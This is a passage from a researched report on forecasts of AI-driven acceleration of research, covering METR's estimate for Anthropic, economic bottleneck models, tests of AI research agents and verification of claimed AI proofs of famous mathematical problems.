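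The November revision instead responded to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR is right, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially.

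This is a big change to base on one estimate. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR itself cautioned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually low. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR also asked for far more concrete evidence. thezvi, who expects fast progress, also thought the revision went too far, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

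In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares these forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work that researchers actually give to AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The original *AI 2027* curve, which had AI completing tasks of several months by now, is more than 100 times too high. Naam accepts that steady doubling would soon close the gap, but he argues that the length of tasks AI can handle in real work is also growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

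The growth rate of AI capability depends on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in its latest figures, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Fitting METR's formula to the midpoints of those ranges gives a 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by October, doubling roughly every five months. The implied 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is crude, with only two points per date, but it suggests that agents are getting better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they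 hand over as the models improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

Naam says the *AI 2027* team had already recognised part of his point, that benchmark times and real-world times could differ a great deal. Their newer method avoids this problem by measuring how much faster engineers work, but that speed-up is hard to measure from outside the companies.

The group defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that would replace the research staff of an AI company, who work mostly on computers, so none of these dates is a forecast about science as a whole. How quickly such an AI would speed up other research depends on the bottlenecks in each field.

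### Compute, power and a possible slowdown

The trend has continued while developers have rapidly increased their spending on computing power, and that spending can't keep growing until 2050 at anything like the recent rate. Suppose a company's largest data centre draws one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, and each year the company builds one that draws twice as much as the last. After twelve years, the newest would need about 4,100 gigawatts, more than the world's present average electricity generation of roughly 3,500. Better chips and algorithms could keep capability growing after power stopped doubling, but all further growth would have to come from them.

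The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" much sooner, from 2027. He attributes part of the recent progress to scaling up reinforcement learning, which started as a tiny share of training. A tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning adds only 9% to the total cost of training if it starts at 1% of the budget, but makes training five and a half times as expensive if it starts at half. If Ord is right, conditions since 2024 were unusually favourable, and the 89-day doubling time is the worst one to extend.

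Infobae reports that METR's staff looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though they had changed their minds several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. They were more confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Naam, however, cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. The disagreement matters because progress that depends on spending will slow when spending slows.

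The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers outcomes by 2030 that range from a plateau to rapid acceleration. New measurements will narrow that range slowly. If the time horizon doubled every four months, by the end of 2027 it would be only about 2.5 times higher than if each doubling took a fifth longer. The upper limit of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already 2.3 times its central value, so the kind of slowdown Ord predicts could be under way for a year or more before the data clearly showed it.

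## Economic models of bottlenecks in automation

Economists estimate how much faster AI would make research, and how much the economy would grow, with models that divide production into tasks, automate some of them, and calculate the change in total output. Even a reliable forecast of what AI will be able to do would not be enough to determine these effects.

The simplest model is a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the work, counted in the time people used to spend on it, and does that share *s* times as fast. The rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* years, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

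1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90% of a research project instantly, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the project finishes in a tenth of the usual time. The project still takes half the usual time if AI does only half of it instantly, and improving the AI's work on that half can't shorten it further.

| Share of the work AI takes over | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
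|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

The ceiling on the speed-up, 1/(1 − *f*), rises steeply as *f* approaches 1. At 100% there is no ceiling, and the project goes as fast as the AI does. This is why forecasts of full automation differ so much from all the others. Someone who expects AI to do 95% of research by 2050 agrees about nearly every task with someone who expects it to do everything, but predicts at most a twentyfold speed-up instead of one with no upper limit.

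Counting tasks instead of time can overstate *f*. If a laboratory hands nine of its ten tasks to AI but the tenth, such as waiting for cells to grow, takes half the project's time, *f* is 50%. The formula also describes only how long one project takes. Scientists with less to do on each experiment could run more of them at once, producing more results per year without getting any single result sooner.

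### Weak links

The formula leaves out cases in which plenty of one thing partly makes up for a shortage of another. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, more of one task is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At 1 or above, no task is essential. Between 0 and 1, tasks are poor substitutes, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite.

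Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks of this kind "weak links". They calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *c* of costs while everything else stays the same. Output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the result is the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti think 0.3 is more realistic. The table shows the results of their formula for their own examples and, in the third row, for research.

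| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| 90% of research | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The tenfold speed-up of research therefore depends on σ as much as on the 90%, and nobody has a good estimate of σ for research. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour across the economy. For AI research itself, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other was inconclusive.

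The weak-links argument about AI goes back to Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who in 2019 modelled AI as the latest form of automation. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, they found that bottlenecks may hold growth down, but that growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones has since extended the argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In the abstract, he points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

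Computers are decent evidence for this view. In Jones's slides, information technology's share of American income stays in the low single digits from the 1980s onwards, even though computers spread to nearly every workplace. Their prices fell so quickly that they became abundant without becoming a large part of the economy.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation mattered in the past. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they had, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The estimate is shaky because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". The estimate also falls to 57% with σ at 0.1. But even the lower figure suggests that growth comes largely from giving machines new tasks, so making AI faster at the tasks it already does would add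 less than people might expect.

The same general approach can give very different answers about the next ten years. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over a decade, the first estimate would make the economy about 1% larger, and the second about 7% larger.

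### Harder ideas and more researchers

Each scientific discovery may also be harder to make than the last. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of components on a computer chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

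This makes a one-time speed-up fade. Jones and Tonetti take from that work a rule in which the growth rate of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the stock of ideas. Suppose ideas grow by 1% a year, and AI then multiplies research effort by ten overnight, after which effort stays constant. Ideas would grow by 10% a year at first. Thirty years later, growth would be back at 1%, and the stock of ideas would have a little more than doubled. On these numbers, AI that made research ten times more productive today would still have a noticeable effect in 2050, but science would no longer be advancing ten times as fast.

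To keep growth high, research effort has to keep growing too, and Noah Smith argues in an October 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion that AI makes this possible. The supply of talented people used to limit the number of researchers, he writes, but anyone with enough chips can run more AI agents. He cites a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the expansion of American research drew in less able people and lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%. Copies of an AI agent would not get worse as their number grew, and they would not need the decades that a person takes to reach the edge of a field.

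Smith is right that part of the decline in research productivity may have come from less able researchers rather than ideas becoming harder to find, but that part is probably modest. A 53% fall in average ability would roughly double the number of researchers needed for the same result, far short of the eighteenfold increase in chip research. More researchers also don't remove the other bottlenecks. Smith concedes that some essential task may still need people, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking. He would bet against this lasting much longer, but accepts that it could last a long time.

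### Models that predict a take-off

In other models, AI adds to the resources that produce better AI. One of the first was Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured AI development in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His main inputs were the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, the smaller amount needed for one that can do 20% of them, and the rates at which spending, chips and algorithms improve. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI can take over further tasks sooner. Davidson estimated about a 50% chance that AI would go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in less than three years.

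Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), covers the whole economy. It has three parts:

1. Investment in data centres and in research on chips and software increases effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI take over more tasks and run more "digital workers" on each.
3. Human and digital workers, together with capital and natural resources, produce output, part of which goes back into AI.

Like Jones and Tonetti, Epoch AI models tasks as poor substitutes, but it assumes that AI can do every task once there is enough effective compute. This version of the model doesn't let AI do research itself, so AI speeds up its own progress only by making the world richer.

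In both models, the speed of automation depends largely on the gap in effective compute between the first substantial automation and full automation. In GATE, each tenfold increase in effective compute across this gap automates the same additional share of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 13 each year. At that pace, AI would cross a 1,000-fold gap in less than three years and a 100-million-fold gap in about seven. Both would take longer if growth in compute slowed. Researchers have not measured this gap and can't do so until AI has crossed most of it.

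Epoch AI found that growth during automation reached 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year, and that the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Even under slower settings, in which investors were uncertain about AI, displaced workers could not change jobs, and companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, its model produced 12% growth by the time AI did 40% of tasks.

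Some of GATE's near-term results are clearly wrong. As Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* pointed out, the default settings had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. One reason is that an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions and immediately puts a fifth of world output into AI. GATE also lets software replace manual workers without robots, which makes automation too easy. But it leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow. Epoch AI describes the results as "conditional forecasts", not its own predictions, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern.

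### Is the loop strong enough?

A loop in which AI improves AI doesn't have to produce an explosion. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, the effect dies away. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

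- **The return to research.** The efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to AI research have each roughly tripled every year, so a 1% increase in research effort gives about a 1% increase in efficiency. This quantity is therefore about 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Each 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which makes this quantity 6.5.
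- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much research effort increases, in effect, with each extra point of capability.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each point adds at least 15% to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for the true figure. For a rough check, they use the 16-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8's score and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, along with Anthropic's engineers' reports of being four times as productive with AI. They think the reported gain is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would be only 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

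At 9%, the product is a little under 0.6. Feedback of this strength can't sustain an acceleration, but in the same model, when outside inputs grow steadily, it would make progress a bit more than twice as fast as those inputs alone would. The feedback also seems to be getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The conclusion also depends on which published estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and keeping the other inputs unchanged raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. If the engineers' fourfold gain were real, the loop would then already sustain itself. Two of the economists wrote in a July note for METR that the calibration was "very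 loose" and meant as a first draft, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Measuring the speed of progress won't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same loop, concludes that AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before therefore doesn't show whether the loop had crossed the threshold.

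An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose the compute needed to train an AI model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress jumps at first, but as that process comes to need almost no compute, the other one limits further progress, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a maximum. If software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed.

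Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI companies could then automate much of their own research while biology continued at closer to its present pace. Progress might later spill over into other fields, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn from far fewer examples. Forecasts about science as a whole therefore depend as much on the size of this spillover as on whether the loop sustains itself.

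### What follows from what

Jones and Tonetti show that if machines can never do 5% of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at that 5%. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, and which one applies depends on whether machines will ever be able to do tasks such as calming a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten class, two of the economists' examples of work that people may keep for decades.

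Their simulations have the same limitation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes machines improve across the whole economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, and no weak links remain, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop working before then. The draft includes a warning that "the numbers may change". A few weeks before the date of that draft, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cited figures from the paper that had output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100.

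Coey thinks economists and AI optimists disagree largely because economists take weak links seriously. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on which tasks will still need people in 2050 and how badly the economy will need those tasks. A σ estimated from seventy years of data on technologies such as tractors and spreadsheets may not hold for machines that can do most office work. But the optimists have no better estimate, and a low σ is a reasonable starting point because it fits how automation has worked so far.

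Conversable Economist interprets Jones's essay as a reason to expect only modest effects on growth for a decade or two. That is fair for the 2030s and perhaps the early 2040s, but it is less informative about 2050. Jones expects that growth could "explode — but slowly", and that AI will change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Law and culture

These models treat more output as better. That works well enough for research, where people want more cures and better batteries, but it works less well for lawmaking, since passing ten times as many laws doesn't make a country ten times better governed.

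Amdahl's law applies to the time it takes to pass a bill. If drafting takes up a tenth of the time between proposal and enactment, instant drafting shortens the process by only a tenth. Consultation, bargaining and votes fill the rest. These are bottlenecks in economic terms, but some of them are deliberate, because they give opponents time to find faults and build support for changes. AI could summarise submissions or test a draft for loopholes, but a legislature that removed the delay would give up some of the scrutiny it exists to provide. Legal protections create other bottlenecks, and Epoch AI lists rules against automating the work of lawyers and judges among the obstacles that *GATE* leaves out.

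In culture, the weak-links argument applies much better within a single work than between works. A brilliant script can't make up for inaudible dialogue, so the tasks that go into a film are poor substitutes for one another. But two pleasant songs are good substitutes for each other on a car journey, so cheap AI songs could replace many human ones without AI having to master every kind of music.

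Attention is the scarce good. Someone who listens to three-minute songs for two hours a day hears 40 of them, whether the world's catalogue holds a hundred million songs or ten billion. AI could produce nearly all the songs in existence and still account for only a small part of what people hear.

AI's share of income could be smaller still. If recorded music becomes almost free, as computing did, people may spend more on whatever remains scarce. Jones suggests that we may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as the arts, music and sports. A concert is hard to automate if the audience is paying to see a person play. Concerts would become relatively more expensive as other things get cheaper, so musicians could earn a growing share of music spending even if they make less of the recorded music as a proportion of the total.

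## AI agents in research: tests, case reports and laboratories' own figures

How far AI can speed up science depends on which steps of research it can already carry out. Independent researchers have tested AI agents on unsolved questions, while AI companies have announced individual discoveries and published figures on AI's share of their own research. Tests with rules fixed in advance include every failure. Announced discoveries show that success is possible, but usually not how many attempts failed, and companies choose what to count in their own figures.

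### Tests that count the failures

Most tests of AI in research use tasks that a program can score, so they don't measure whether an AI can decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise that an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills too in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so that the answers couldn't be looked up, and gave each question to an AI agent. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

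One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, and web access.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas, but the agents tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave them up too quickly, and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled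 on a method after five.

An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, most of the failures recurred, which makes it less likely that the original supporting software caused them.

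The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own approaches and may have preferred them. The paper acknowledges that its core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But twelve collaborators had recorded their expectations beforehand, and these were not all too optimistic. They gave a median chance of 30% to at least a "weak accept", while nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, although the agents resolved nearly all of their errors.

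Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a computer can check the answer. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, an AI had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each AI got one attempt per problem, without internet access, and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of five AIs tested, solved two of the 68 (3%).

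The 3% figure soon became a poor guide to what AI could do. By 29 October, people and AI systems between them had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model. The two figures don't measure progress on one test, since OpenAI's model didn't work under Epoch AI's rules and the 17 include solutions from any source. But the OpenAI model's solutions show that AI could solve serious open problems within about two months of the 3% result.

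### An AI-written paper that passed review

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, chooses a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Nature* published an account of it in March 2026. The evidence for its ability comes from peer review. *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2* reports that the team submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, and that one scored above the average acceptance threshold. According to Sakana AI, three reviewers gave that manuscript 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33.

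Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* describes the venue as a top-tier conference, but it was a workshop, which has a lower bar than the conference that hosts it. The article also reports that almost a third of the human-written papers failed to clear the same bar. If so, more than two-thirds of them passed, compared with one of the three AI-written papers, though three papers are too few to show much.

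Peer review is also an unreliable measure of research quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted. Sakana AI avoided this problem by disclosing all three of its submissions, but a single acceptance is still weak evidence that its system reliably does good research.

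The AI Scientist works without people for longer than most systems because it also picks its own topic. But the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) notes that the system can so far do research only in computer science, where an experiment is a program.

### Proofs of famous problems

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had found them in existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The claims of autumn 2026 are far better supported, though some have been checked more thoroughly than others.

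| Claim | Announced | State of checking in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations break down, with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean proof published; the prize's organisers have not finished their review |
| 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results by 11 October; three manuscripts withdrawn |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Accepted by five physicists whom OpenAI convened; written proof unpublished |
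| Navier–Stokes equations break down without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | Not yet fully checkable, because a data file is missing |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, working with Claude) | 20 November | Certified by the Lean community; no full written version released |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth motion can break down in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof uses an outside force to drive the fluid, which the prize's problem statement allows. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems. The effort grew to as many as 10,000 agents, which worked for about 88 hours and used millions of dollars of computing.

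People chose those six problems, and some may have contributed more. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly in OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether their drafts had reached the model. OpenAI at first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Outsiders can't check this, so it is less certain that the AI worked independently than that the theorem is true.

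The October release is better evidence of typical performance, because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it gave the model. There were about 4,000, and most results used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI published about nine groups of results per hundred problems. This is only a rough success rate, because one group can cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model.

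OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that an advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but did not endorse the findings. The 42% figure for Lean proofs comes from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

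### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the exact statement in the code. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the problem mathematicians care about, and that any accompanying paper contains the same argument.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper seems to have failed on the second point. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, found that one estimate in the written proof is stronger than its counterpart in the Lean code. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

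The Riemann hypothesis received a more thorough check. It states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would limit how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from the usual estimate. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that they completed within about a day:

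1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof-checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the exported proof.

This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, stronger than the evidence for most published proofs when they appear. It is weaker evidence that AI can do such work alone. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, Alpöge says that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood, after which Claude "far outpaced me".

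The Yang–Mills result covers only the existence half of its Millennium problem, and the other half, the mass gap, remains open. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guesses in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that a solution to the mass gap is "pretty far off". He says the existence proof could build on techniques from the 1980s, and there is no such starting point for the mass gap. The physicists on OpenAI's committee checked that the Lean statement of the existence result matched the question, but they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

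Some other successes also relied heavily on existing work. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result from GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Such cases could mean that AI is good at solving problems people have nearly solved, and that its progress will slow once those run out. The Riemann proof is the obvious test, but nobody can say how much of it is new until someone writes it out in readable form.

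Either way, if the Navier–Stokes proof stands, AI solved a Millennium problem 24 years before the even-chance date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

### The companies' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic also measure the share of their own AI research that AI does. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", its term for a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

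Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Staff still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright. If Anthropic's models are similarly lenient, the 26% figure is too high. The increase since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, provided the rating method didn't change.

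If the 26% is a share of the time people used to spend, Amdahl's law limits the resulting speed-up to 1.35 times, even if Claude works instantly. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October. On this reading of the 26%, AI could account for that whole increase only if it also sped up the work that people still led.

The companies' announcements can leave out important details. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company didn't mention this in the smaller model's 81-page technical documentation. Both companies also stand to gain from appearing close to automated research.

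OpenAI's March 2028 target will be useful mainly because it is close. It is the company's own goal, and OpenAI could declare success by its own definition. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts that AI will be fully capable of building better AI systems by 2028, according to Hindustan Times. A shadow evaluation on fresh questions would test that prediction better than another company index.

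### Why mathematics moved first

Answers in mathematics and in much of programming take little effort to check, which makes reinforcement learning easier there. Even unsolved problems can serve as training tasks, since Lean can check a proof without a known solution to compare it with. Because checking is easy, a trained model can also make thousands of attempts at a problem and keep only those that pass.

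A simple calculation shows how much the value of repeated attempts depends on the price of a check. Suppose an attempt costs *g* to produce and *c* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*. One success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so it costs

(g + c) / p

The figures below are illustrative.

| Cost and quality of attempts | If a check costs 10 cents | If a check costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
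| $10 each, 1 in 100 succeeds | $1,010 | $1,001,000 |
| Free, 1 in 100 succeeds | $10 | $1,000,000 |
| Free, 1 in 10 succeeds | $1 | $100,000 |

AI that produces ideas at no cost makes a discovery about a hundred times cheaper when the ideas are cheap to check, but saves almost nothing when each check is a laboratory experiment. AI can still help a great deal in the second case, but only by producing better ideas, so that fewer experiments fail.

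Unreliable checks can also let through more wrong findings than correct ones. Suppose 1% of AI-generated findings are correct, and reviewers accept all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 findings, they would accept 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted findings would be correct. Producing more findings would not raise that percentage, and would probably lower it if reviewers became overworked.

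Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods did, and it won Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel prize in 2024. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories over decades. Few fields have so many verified answers.

Drugs designed with AlphaFold's successors still have to go through slow testing. Hindustan Times reports that Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, has 17 candidate molecules under development. Each must be shown to work in patients before it counts as a treatment, however quickly AI designed it.

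There is a dispute over who did the work behind Claude's best-known result in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had used Claude to discover a potential successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, Claude may have contributed an important step, but it built on the group's findings. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but no equivalent check shows how much of a discovery in biology came from the AI and how much from the people who supplied the data.

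Robots can make some laboratory checks cheaper. Researchers in Sweden have built a system that covers the whole research process, from hypothesis to interpretation, with minimal human input, according to Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026). It studies yeast, which suits automation because it grows quickly and in tiny volumes. The same design would help much less in research on ageing or forests, where the pace depends on how fast the organisms age or grow.

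Optimists expect skills learned in mathematics to carry over to other fields. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argues that large general systems eventually beat specialised ones, and Hindustan Times cites preliminary research in which training a model on protein folding also improved its general reasoning. If skills do carry over, AI will guess better even in fields where it can't easily check its answers. That would raise *p* in the formula, which could help a great deal, but it would not lower *c*.

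### Which sciences a forecast can cover

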